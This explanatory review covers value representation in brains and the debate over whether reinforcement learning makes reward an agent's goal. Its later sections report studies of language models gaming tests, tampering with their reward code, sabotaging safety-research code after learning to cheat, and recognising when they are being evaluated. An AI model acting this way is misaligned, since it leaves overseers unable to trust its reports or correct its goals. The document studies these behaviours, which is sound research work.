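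Experiments that switch the region off give less consistent results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the inner part of the region in rats and found no change in how they chose between goods. The same laboratory had earlier silenced the outer part, also without effect. The silencing method worked, because it disrupted the same rats' behavior in a different task, where each reward took more work than the last. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the outer part made mice's choices erratic. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a part of the region and a connected part of the striatum. The teams used different tasks and silenced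 somewhat different areas, which may explain the disagreement. For now, value signals in a region are only moderate evidence that an animal needs them to choose.

### Whether the brain has a common scale

Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain may not normally represent value at all. By value they mean the worth of a single item, independent of the alternatives, on a common scale that applies equally to food, water and free time. They accept that the brain can calculate such values if necessary, but a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth.

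One of Hayden and Niv's objections is that the supposed value neurons often respond to comparisons. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to option B when the alternative was the better option A, and strongly when the alternative was the worse option C. The neurons might be adjusting their limited range of firing to the options available, but Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons represent preference, which is the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

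Another objection is that many other things rise and fall with value, such as attention and the vigor of movement. When an experiment has only three or four options, neurons that merely identify the options can look like value neurons, because some will happen to fire most for the best option and least for the worst. The activity of most orbitofrontal neurons is unrelated to value, and some neurons fire less as value increases, as we would expect if these neurons were only identifying options.

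Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons represent value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, presented together for the first time, should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of nobody who had tried this. They also suggest changing which option someone chooses without changing what the options are worth, for example by repeatedly drawing attention to one of them. Orbitofrontal activity does change after this, which suggests that it follows preference. The stimulation experiments do not rule this out, because changing a preference signal should alter choices too.

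Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that adjusts only its tendencies to act may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. One cannot tell from these numbers that the fourth action was as good as the third, or that the second was better than the first.

People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. In one experiment, they learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair but had a clearly lower value. They could also make this mistake if the brain recalibrated its scale of value for each pair, but then the two pairs would not share a common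 scale.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that a learner of this kind still needs a common scale while learning. It adds up the rewards that follow an action and strengthens or weakens that action according to the total. To add the rewards, it has to count food, safety and everything else in the same units. The scale may therefore be necessary for learning even if the learner never uses it to choose.

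This seems right, but it puts the common scale in the teaching process rather than in what the learner has learned. Anyone who examined the four tendencies after training would still find 0, 0, 1 and 0, and could not tell from them that the action was for juice. Sripada also accepts that some choices may not depend on a common scale, so the dispute is probably best settled separately for each kind of choice.

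### Values in how an agent divides its options

Some values may not be in the reward system. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household but became an atheist and rejected rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. When she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether to have something spicy, she might have eaten something else.

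In reinforcement learning, the *state space* is the set of situations and actions that the learner distinguishes. Aronowitz imagines three artificial agents working in the same hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and has to represent their height. Another finds its way through and needs only a floor plan. The third clears obstacles from the paths and has to represent the weight of objects. Someone who knew only an agent's state space could probably guess what the agent was for.

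The agents' designer would choose each state space to suit the reward, weighing the quality of the resulting plans against the computation they required. The state space would then only reflect a goal already in the reward. Aronowitz argues that people are different because their divisions come from many sources besides their current rewards. For example, French tends to use a new verb when a moving object changes direction, while German often does not. French speakers watching a video are also more likely than German speakers to say that a new event begins at the change. Revising all such divisions whenever one's values changed would be risky and take a lot of effort, so a creature with limited capacity might sensibly keep old ones. Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are part of what people value, not just evidence of it.

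The evidence for this is indirect, since Aronowitz found no study of whether people's past values persist in how they divide their options. It is also debatable whether Masha's question expresses a value or is only left over from one. The question affects what she eats, but the order of dishes on a menu might too. If she would not mind finding cheese in her hamburger, the question seems better described as a habit of thought. Either way, a researcher who measured only how rewarding Masha found each dish would fail to predict some of her choices.

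### Reading a language model's map

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. *Probing* means training a small separate program to predict some property, such as the location of a maze's exit, from these numbers. A linear probe can only weight the activations and add them up, while a larger probe can combine them in more complicated ways. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the property.

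*Steering* tests whether such information matters by changing the activations while the model runs. A common method is to average the activations in two contrasting sets of cases, take the difference v, and add some multiple of it:

new activations = old activations + α × v

If v affects behavior, a positive α should push the behavior one way and a negative α the other.

Arghal and colleagues, whose model tended to move toward useless keys, also looked for maps and plans in its activations. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and the model could always see the whole maze. The team recorded activations just before and just after the model's written reasoning, and trained probes on them to identify what was in each square.

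The larger probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. In 11 × 11 mazes, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Depending on the size of the maze, it recognized 83% to 99% of the true goal squares, but it also labeled neighboring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two squares from the goal on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls than goals.

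The team then worked out which moves would be best if the decoded map were accurate, and on average 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of the maze, which behavior alone could not have shown.

However, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87%. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, we would expect its moves to fit that map better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one square for the agent and one for the goal ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real maze did, but extra candidates also make more moves count as correct. Chance may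 also explain some of the excused mistakes, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning, and 41.5% using those from before. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations worked better, though the probe got all of the first five right only 7.3% of the time (about 0.1% would be expected by chance). The decoded map's accuracy also fell during the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The model seems to have moved from representing the maze and a rough plan to representing its next move.

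Finally, the team replaced some activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations at every layer, either at the tokens describing the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing one layer's activations at the tokens where they had decoded the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze is similar to showing the model a new maze, so the experiment does not establish that the decoded map guided its moves.

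Even if it did, the map would mainly show what the model believed about the maze. A mouse represents a cat's location to avoid the cat, and a probe would detect that location just as well as the cheese's. To infer a goal from a map, a researcher also has to find out how the system uses it.

### A direction for doing well or badly

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) looked for a representation of success and failure in language models that they trained with reinforcement learning in a maze of emoji. They chose the emoji to avoid good or bad associations. In one version, the models earned reward for reaching a ruler and were punished for reaching a card index, while receipts were neutral. They then compared activations for moves that led to the ruler, moves that led to the card index, and neutral moves, and derived one vector for reward and one for punishment.

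The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Subtracting each average from the other would have guaranteed this, but Han reports in an online discussion of *How's it going?* that the team got the same result when they measured both vectors from neutral moves alone.

Han and colleagues tested the vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively in their reasoning, refuse harmless requests and express more uncertainty. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Even without steering, activations moved toward the reward vector when a model answered mathematical and multiple-choice questions correctly, and toward the punishment vector when it answered wrongly. This held at different levels of confidence, so the vectors do not measure confidence alone.

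The effects remained when the team swapped which emoji earned reward, appeared across several families of models, and largely persisted when the team used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Vectors taken from trained models had the same steering effects in models that had never seen the maze, and the team found similar effects in models with only pretraining. Before maze training, the axis did not distinguish the rewarded emoji from the punished one, so the training apparently connected the emoji to an axis that already existed.

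Han and colleagues call this a *functional welfare* axis, meaning that it represents how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. They do not claim that the models experience anything. The axis does not identify the goals, because a model that pursues rulers and a model that pursues card indexes could have the same reading when they succeed. As with a reward value, we can't interpret the reading until we know what it is connected to.

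The reading could still be useful in an experiment. If a model had learned to find cheese in a corner, we could move the cheese and see whether the reading rose at the cheese or at the corner. As with behavioral measures, though, we would have to choose which outcomes to compare, and a high reading might reflect success at something else, such as the task in the prompt. We also don't know whether a goal learned in the maze extends beyond it. Han thinks the models probably do not "like" the rewarded emoji in other settings, although the team did not study this rigorously.

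In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction without training a model in a maze. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They took paragraphs written when the player had just discovered the rule and compared the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before and after the point where the paragraph satisfied it. Steering the model in the positive direction made it more confident in its answers to math problems and less likely to change its approach, while steering in the negative direction did the opposite.

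Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model to prefer a particular word when choosing from a list. The preferred word had the highest reading on the axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% before training. A researcher who assumed that the model preferred the option with the highest reading would still have been wrong almost two-thirds of the time. The reading did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's list, and increasing it there did not make the model choose the word more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable an item is.

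### Unused and ambiguous representations

The main difficulty with all these methods is that a system may not use a representation that researchers can decode, and one it does use may have several interpretations. Ward, Lin and colleagues illustrate the first problem in *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*. They computed a direction related to backtracking from the activations of a base model that had not yet been fine-tuned for reasoning. Adding this direction to the fine-tuned reasoning model made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction was present in both models, so finding it would not have shown which of them used it to control backtracking.

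Steering can show that a representation affects behavior, but not always why. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a 2026 forum post, points out that the functional welfare axis combines a model's monitoring of its success with its reactions to success and failure. Steering toward the reward vector might make a model react better to failure, or it might make the model falsely believe it has succeeded.

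The same ambiguity arises when steering makes a model refuse a harmless request. The model may expect to fail, or it may have become more inclined to refuse regardless of its chances of success. An experimenter could test this by giving it an easier version of the request under the same steering. If it then agreed, the first explanation would be more likely, but the experimenter would have had to go back to a behavioral test to interpret the internal representation.

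## Whether reinforcement learning makes reward the agent's goal

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This definition can suggest that a well-trained agent wants the reward signal itself, and some people who worry about advanced AI have drawn that conclusion. They expect such an agent to take control of whatever produces its reward and keep the signal as high as possible. The same reasoning would imply that every well-trained rat ends up wanting dopamine.

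The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the view that reinforcement learning makes reward the agent's goal in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person trains a robot to put trash away by pressing a reward button each time it does. Turner would call the robot a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably preferred reward without putting the trash away to putting the trash away without reward. Earning a lot of reward by tidying up is not enough. The definition concerns only what the robot chooses, so a robot could meet it without representing reward at all.

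Turner expects that agents trained by reinforcement learning will mostly not be reward optimizers. He also thinks it is usually a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of how good outcomes are. In his view, the function guides how training changes a network, and what the changed network will pursue is an open question.

### One step of learning

Turner's argument applies most clearly to *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy so that rewarded actions become more likely. Imagine an agent with two possible actions, A and B, and a score for each. It converts the scores into probabilities:

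probability of A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The agent takes action A and earns a reward of 1. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then changes each score by this amount:

change in score = step size × reward × slope

The slope is the rate at which the log probability of the chosen action rises with that score. It is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the score of A, and −0.5 for the score of B. With a step size of 0.1, the score of A rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the score of B falls by 0.05. The probability of A is now e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05), or about 0.525. Other rewards for the same action would have had these effects:

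| Reward for A | Change in score of A | Change in score of B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.550 |
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0.475 |

Reward scales the change, but it is not an input to the policy, which computes its probabilities from the scores alone. If the engineers deleted the reward after this step, the agent would still choose A 52.5% of the time. The reward of 1 also does not indicate why A earned it. In a large network, the scores depend on the situation and the method changes millions of parameters at once, but reward still scales the changes without being an input to the policy.

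The agent also learns only from actions it takes. Suppose putting trash away earns a reward of 1 and pressing the reward button earns 10, but the agent starts with only a 0.1% chance of pressing the button. Each time it puts trash away, it becomes very slightly less likely to press the button. But if it happens to press the button once, the probability of another press jumps from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and a few more presses would make it a habit. So the same agent with the same rewards could end up tidying or pressing the button, depending on which actions it happened to try.

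### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner's argument has roughly four steps:

1. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations.
2. It does so mainly by building on what the agent was already thinking, or computing, when it acted.
3. Early in training, the agent's computations concern things like trash, not reward.
4. By the time the agent understands its reward, it has other goals, and it will avoid replacing them.

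He illustrates this with someone who goes out for pizza after work. They may be thinking that it will be fun to see their friends and that the pizza place is nearby, and the taste of the pizza strengthens these thoughts. If they were also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the taste strengthens that thought too, making them a little more like a reward optimizer, but it does not create the thought.

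One might expect a robot to start thinking about reward early on, because reward always follows success. Turner replies that if the robot works in a blue room, blue walls always accompany success too, but nobody expects it to start tidying for the sake of blue walls. This comparison is weaker than it looks because reward, unlike the color of the walls, depends on what the robot does, so thinking about reward could help it choose what to do.

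A more common argument for reward as the goal is that training selects the agents that get the most reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people mostly do not try to have as many descendants as possible. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks humans are poor evidence here because human brains do much more than search for behavior that earns high reward.

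Mathematical proofs also show that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that under this assumption, anyone would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents do not explore like this, and one that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

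The last step is the most speculative. Turner imagines a robot that cares about tidying and decides not to press its reward button, because it predicts that pressing would make it press more in future and tidy less. In the discussion below the essay, Jacob Cannell objects that a robot able to predict how reward would change it could also predict the reward, and would pursue it. Turner replies that people noticed that vices are self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew that the brain had a reward system. Both accounts are coherent, and they differ over whether the robot uses its predictions to pursue tidiness or reward, which is the question at issue. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope notes that even a robot that did not want reward might seize the button to stop anyone from using it to change its goals.

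Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He withdrew this a few months later because it is not generally true of policy-gradient methods. These methods change whichever parameters would have made the rewarded action more likely, and these need not be the parameters behind the agent's actual reasons for acting. This weakens the second step, though it remains plausible that a network learns most easily by extending what it already does.

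His conclusion is also more moderate than his title. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not primarily. He admits that if people had to choose between eating pizza without enjoying it and having only the enjoyment, most would probably choose the enjoyment unless they were very hungry. By his own test, these people are acting a bit like reward optimizers, at least if pleasure is the relevant reward.

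### Agents that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and colleagues, showed that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what earned its reward. In the paper's best-known test, the team trained agents on 100,000 different levels of the video game CoinRun for 200 million steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching it and nothing for anything else. When the team then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

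An agent that keeps running right will often hit the coin by accident, so a success rate means little without a comparison. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

An agent whose goal was either coins or reward would have gone to the coin, which still gave a reward of 10. The agent had therefore learned some other goal. However, the network's only input was the game's pixels, and it had no obvious way to represent reward separately from coins and walls. The experiment is strong evidence that training on a reward need not produce an agent that pursues that reward, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that have a concept of reward.

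The agent may not have had a single target. The training method uses an *actor*, which is the policy, connected to a *critic*, which estimates value and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent right, through the wall, all 114 times. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both were trained with reward from the same coin.

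Agents pursued other substitutes in other tests. Agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with more chests than keys. When tested with more keys than chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes got stuck trying to collect the on-screen pictures of keys they already had. The agents had needed keys to get reward and had come across keys more often than reward, which may have made keys easier to learn about.

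More varied training makes agents more likely to learn the intended goal. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents were much more likely to go to it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested smaller percentages in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In two of their three simulated mazes, agents given ordinary training learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated it from the substitute. In the third, about 1% was enough.

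They also explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner still gets about 99% of the available reward. If training stops once the policy is within 2% of the best possible score, it could produce either this mouse or one that wants cheese. They propose training instead on the mazes with the most *regret*, which is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent gets. The corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and up to 1 in the others, so training keeps giving it mazes where the cheese has moved. The most powerful version worked even when the cheese was away from the corner in only one maze in 100,000, but it needed a program that could calculate the best possible reward in every maze. With cruder estimates, the method sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

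Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent whose inputs included its own past reward. It had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always went in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, losing reward at one sphere after another. If its goal had been reward and it had understood the reward input, it would have stopped following and looked for the right order itself. It seems to have learned to follow its partner, a strategy that had always earned reward in training.

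Shah and colleagues define a goal by behavior, and do not require an agent to represent or desire it. By this definition, a language model can acquire the wrong goal from examples, without any reward. They gave Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask the user for each number. When they gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

### Policies and planners

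Turner later added a note that his essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns what to do without learning to predict the results of its actions. A *planner*, by contrast, predicts the outcome of each action, scores the outcomes, and takes the action whose outcome scores highest. If the scores come from a reward function, reward is an input to every decision, and changing the function changes the agent's behavior at once.

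It might seem obvious that a planner wants reward, but this depends on what the function scores. With the trash robot, there are at least three cases:

| Agent | Score for putting trash away | Score for pressing the button | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that has never pressed the button | No prediction | No prediction | Puts trash away out of habit |
| Planner that scores how much trash is in the can | 1 | 0 | Puts trash away |
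| Planner that predicts the number the button delivers | 1 | 10 | Presses the button |

Both planners maximize a reward function, but only the one that predicts the button's number is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The one that scores trash would not choose to rewrite its function so that everything scored 10, because it would evaluate that plan with its current function, and the plan puts no trash in the can. So "maximizing reward" can mean bringing about what a reward function favors or bringing about the signal, and people on both sides of this debate sometimes switch between these meanings.

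Turner accepts that a pure enough planner would maximize reward. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable way the world might work and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. He thinks AIXI would take permanent control of its reward, but that we can learn little from it about systems anyone will build. Real systems mix planning with learned habits and judgments. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches through possible moves but relies on a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Turner does not count the whole system as optimizing reward, because most of its skill comes from the network. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, does count it, because with enough searching the program will give up anything it has learned to value, such as capturing pieces, if that helps it win. They seem to agree about how the program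 works but disagree about how important planning must be before a system counts as optimizing reward.

A planner's reward function can also be mistaken, particularly if the planner learned it from people. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she likes the taste of vegetables. Marklund et al. prove that even slightly confusing means with ends in this way can be disastrous for an agent that maximizes the reward function it learned.

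Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent waits 98 steps on average, spends one step on an unpleasant means worth −1, then spends one step at an end worth 20, and the cycle repeats. The full cycle earns (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step. If the learned function scores the means as +1 instead of −1, the cycle scores 21/100 = 0.21 per step, while staying at the means forever scores 1. A perfect planner therefore stays there, at a true reward of −1 per step, and never reaches the end again. The agents that collected useless keys made a similar mistake through habit, but this planner makes it by correctly maximizing the learned function. So planning does not guarantee that the learned target will match the trigger.

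Gwern's main objection is that model-free training can itself produce something like a planner. Suppose the left lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, and the two occasionally swap. A simple network with no inputs can learn to choose the left lever, but if the levers swap after training has stopped, it will keep choosing left forever. Engineers could use the same method to train a network that has a memory and receives its recent rewards as input. After a swap, this network chooses left a few more times and then changes to right, even though its parameters stay the same.

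We can estimate when the network should switch levers. Suppose the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 100. A failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped (80% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the odds by 4. After three failures in a row the odds are 64 to 100, and after four they are 256 to 100, so the network should now choose the right-hand lever. A network that behaves like this responds to reward much more flexibly than the policy with two scores did, even though it was trained with a model-free method.

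This is a good objection to the idea that reward can affect a model-free policy only by changing its parameters. It does not show that the network is a reward optimizer, because getting reward is the whole task here and the network has no separate task to sacrifice for it. The network might also be using reward as evidence of which lever is better, as de Font-Reaulx thinks people do. The agent that followed its partner past the wrong spheres also had its reward as an input, and mostly disregarded it. Whether an agent pays attention to reward seems to depend on whether it needed to in order to do well in training. The network with a memory needed to because the levers kept swapping, whereas the other agent could usually rely on its expert.

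### Whether varied training favors reward

Every substitute in these experiments failed once training was varied enough that the cheese was no longer always in the corner and the coin was no longer always on the right. Christiano and others argue that anything other than reward itself will sometimes fail to predict reward. So if an agent understands its situation well, doing whatever it expects to earn reward should outperform trying to complete the task, and training should eventually favor it.

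Training on high-regret levels can remove useful differences between the agent's goal and the reward, as well as harmful ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels that the method finds. If some of those levels contained an error in the reward, such as a button that gave the mouse a reward of 10, a mouse that ignored the button would have high regret. The method would then keep training the mouse on those levels until it learned to press the button.

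Turner himself noted in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks might favor thinking about reward. If an agent both solves mazes and writes sonnets, a tendency to run to corners helps only with mazes, but thinking about reward could help with both. Researchers have since built a simple mathematical model of this idea. Suppose a language model thinks about what its grader will reward on 1% of its attempts, and these attempts earn 0.2 more reward on average. The pressure to do this more often is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. If the language model trains on only one kind of task, it may become good at that task before such a small pressure has much effect, and thinking about the grader will then stop earning extra reward. But with 100 kinds of task, if this way of thinking carries over from each task to all the others, the combined pressure is 100 times as large. Training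 therefore has to be more varied for such thinking to prevail when it is rarer at the start.

This depends on the model's assumption that thinking about the grader transfers between tasks better than ordinary skill does. But arithmetic and careful reading are also useful in many tasks, and neither requires thinking about a grader. Thinking about the grader might also waste effort when the task is clear.

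The goal of doing whatever task the user has set is a stronger alternative to reward than any particular skill, because it applies to every task and pursuing it earns reward whenever the grader is right. The two goals lead to different actions only when the grader makes a mistake that the model can recognize. If this happens in 1% of tasks, a model that always does the task properly still gets about 99% of the available reward. The reasoning about the mouse and the corner then applies again, and training might stop at either goal.

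Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, doubts that the differences are so rare. When people rate a model's answers, the model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating than by working out which answer is best. If so, nearly every training example slightly favors pursuing reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replies that a small advantage may not decide the outcome, because other features of training can favor a different policy. For example, language-model training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. An agent that already likes doing tasks might also avoid situations in which it would learn to prefer reward. This seems more likely for an agent that chooses its own experiences than for a language model whose developers choose its prompts, although the language model still chooses which answers to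 try.

So the argument from varied training gives a reason to expect some pressure toward reward, and the pressure probably grows as tasks become more varied and models learn more about their graders. It does not show that the pressure is strong enough to make reward the agent's goal. It also cannot distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from changing it, because both earn the same reward in training. The argument also leaves open whether such an agent would care about the grader's opinion, the number in the computer's memory, or the change to its own parameters, since these always occur together in ordinary training.

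### Models that have read about reward

In the essay, Turner mainly considered an agent that starts out knowing nothing, like the robot with the trash. Such an agent would learn about trash first and about reward much later, if at all, after its main goals had formed. People are somewhat like this, since children care about their friends and toys long before they hear about dopamine. The essay also mentioned that a language model would begin reinforcement learning with different computations, and that Turner had not yet analyzed this case.

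In 2025, he conceded that it undermines part of his argument. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that cheat before it receives its first reward, so it can think about reward from the start. If such thoughts lead to higher scores, training can strengthen them. In the button example, pretraining may take the agent from almost never trying the action to trying it regularly. This fits Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation, in which only the model that already produced the quotation more often learned to produce it reliably.

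Turner gave two other reasons for considering reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. First, models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems are obsessed with reward, and a model that comes to see itself as a clever AI system may imitate them. Second, language models have turned out to be easier to direct than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably create one by telling a model to prioritize reward and then training it to do so.

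He still thinks that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimizer unless someone is trying to make one. He distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming. A model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem has met the tests' criteria in an unintended way, but it need not have reward as its goal.

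To make the prediction testable, he listed what would prove him wrong. When a model clearly had to choose between completing the task and getting a higher reward signal, it would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time, in many different settings. This preference would have to result from ordinary training, without instructions or examples telling the model to maximize reward. The model would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the grader.

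This last requirement makes the prediction much less likely to be proved wrong. In every task, a model might work out what its grader will reward and do that instead of what the user wants, without ever tampering with the reward function. It could pass the test of choices in the 2022 essay and still not count against the 2025 prediction unless its answers also deceived the grader. Christiano's argument is mostly about models like this, so Turner could be right about tampering and Christiano could also be right about what training favors.

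Turner also proposed a way to test whether pretraining on text about reward helps turn a model into a reward optimizer. If someone does produce a reward optimizer, researchers could repeat the training with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, reinforcement learning or cheating on rewards. If the new model also became a reward optimizer, the training itself would probably be enough to explain it. If it did not, the original model may have become one partly because of what people had written about AI.

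## Whether language models pursue what their graders reward

Researchers can now test parts of this debate on language models that write out their reasoning. Some models earn high scores in ways their developers did not intend, and some discuss their graders as they work. People often call all of this "reward hacking" and conclude that the models want reward. But the phrase covers several different things:

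- *Specification gaming* means meeting the letter of a task or test in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the inputs in a test and prints the expected answers.
- *Reward tampering* means altering the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward, for example by opening the file that holds the score and changing the number.
- *Reward-seeking* means conditioning behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a request for a random odd number, followed by a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model, an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3, answered 4.

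A model can do one of these without the others. It might habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model might solve every problem honestly because it expects the grader to check. The distinctions can also be unclear. If a model has to speed up a program and makes the timer report zero seconds, the timer could count as part of the task or as part of the mechanism that computes the reward.

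### What gaming a test shows

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to game simple tasks will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks it could game, from telling users what they wanted to hear about politics to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. Claude changed its reward in no more than a few dozen of about 33,000 trials.

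This rate is now mostly of historical interest, since models have changed so much. It was also hard to interpret at the time, because a model that rarely tampers may either not want the reward signal or not think of changing it. The few cases of tampering don't establish that Claude wanted reward either, because it had already learned to edit a file that recorded its success, and the reward code was another such file.

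A tendency to game tests can also develop without any reward. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI trained two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of 13 kinds of exploit in coding problems, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to use exploits, both models found about 35% of these new ones. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. GPT-OSS had clearly learned something more general than the 13 kinds of exploit it was shown, but it did so by imitation. It may have acquired a habit of looking for shortcuts in code without learning to pursue high scores.

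*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 conference, reports a similar result for exploits that models first learned through reinforcement learning. Other models could learn the same exploits by imitating those models. In several cases, though, the exploits were harder to remove from the models trained with reinforcement learning than from the imitators. The exploits carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

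Learning to cheat on training tasks can make a model behave worse elsewhere. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

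When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it showed much less of the other bad behavior. The cheats earned the same reward whether they were allowed or forbidden, so reward alone can't explain the difference. This weakens the inference that the model had come to want reward and would do anything to get it. The model may instead have learned from the forbidden cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules.

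### What models write about their graders

A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, might seem a better guide to its goals. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines this reasoning in versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. *Metagaming* here means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. It became more common during training, in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tasks like these.

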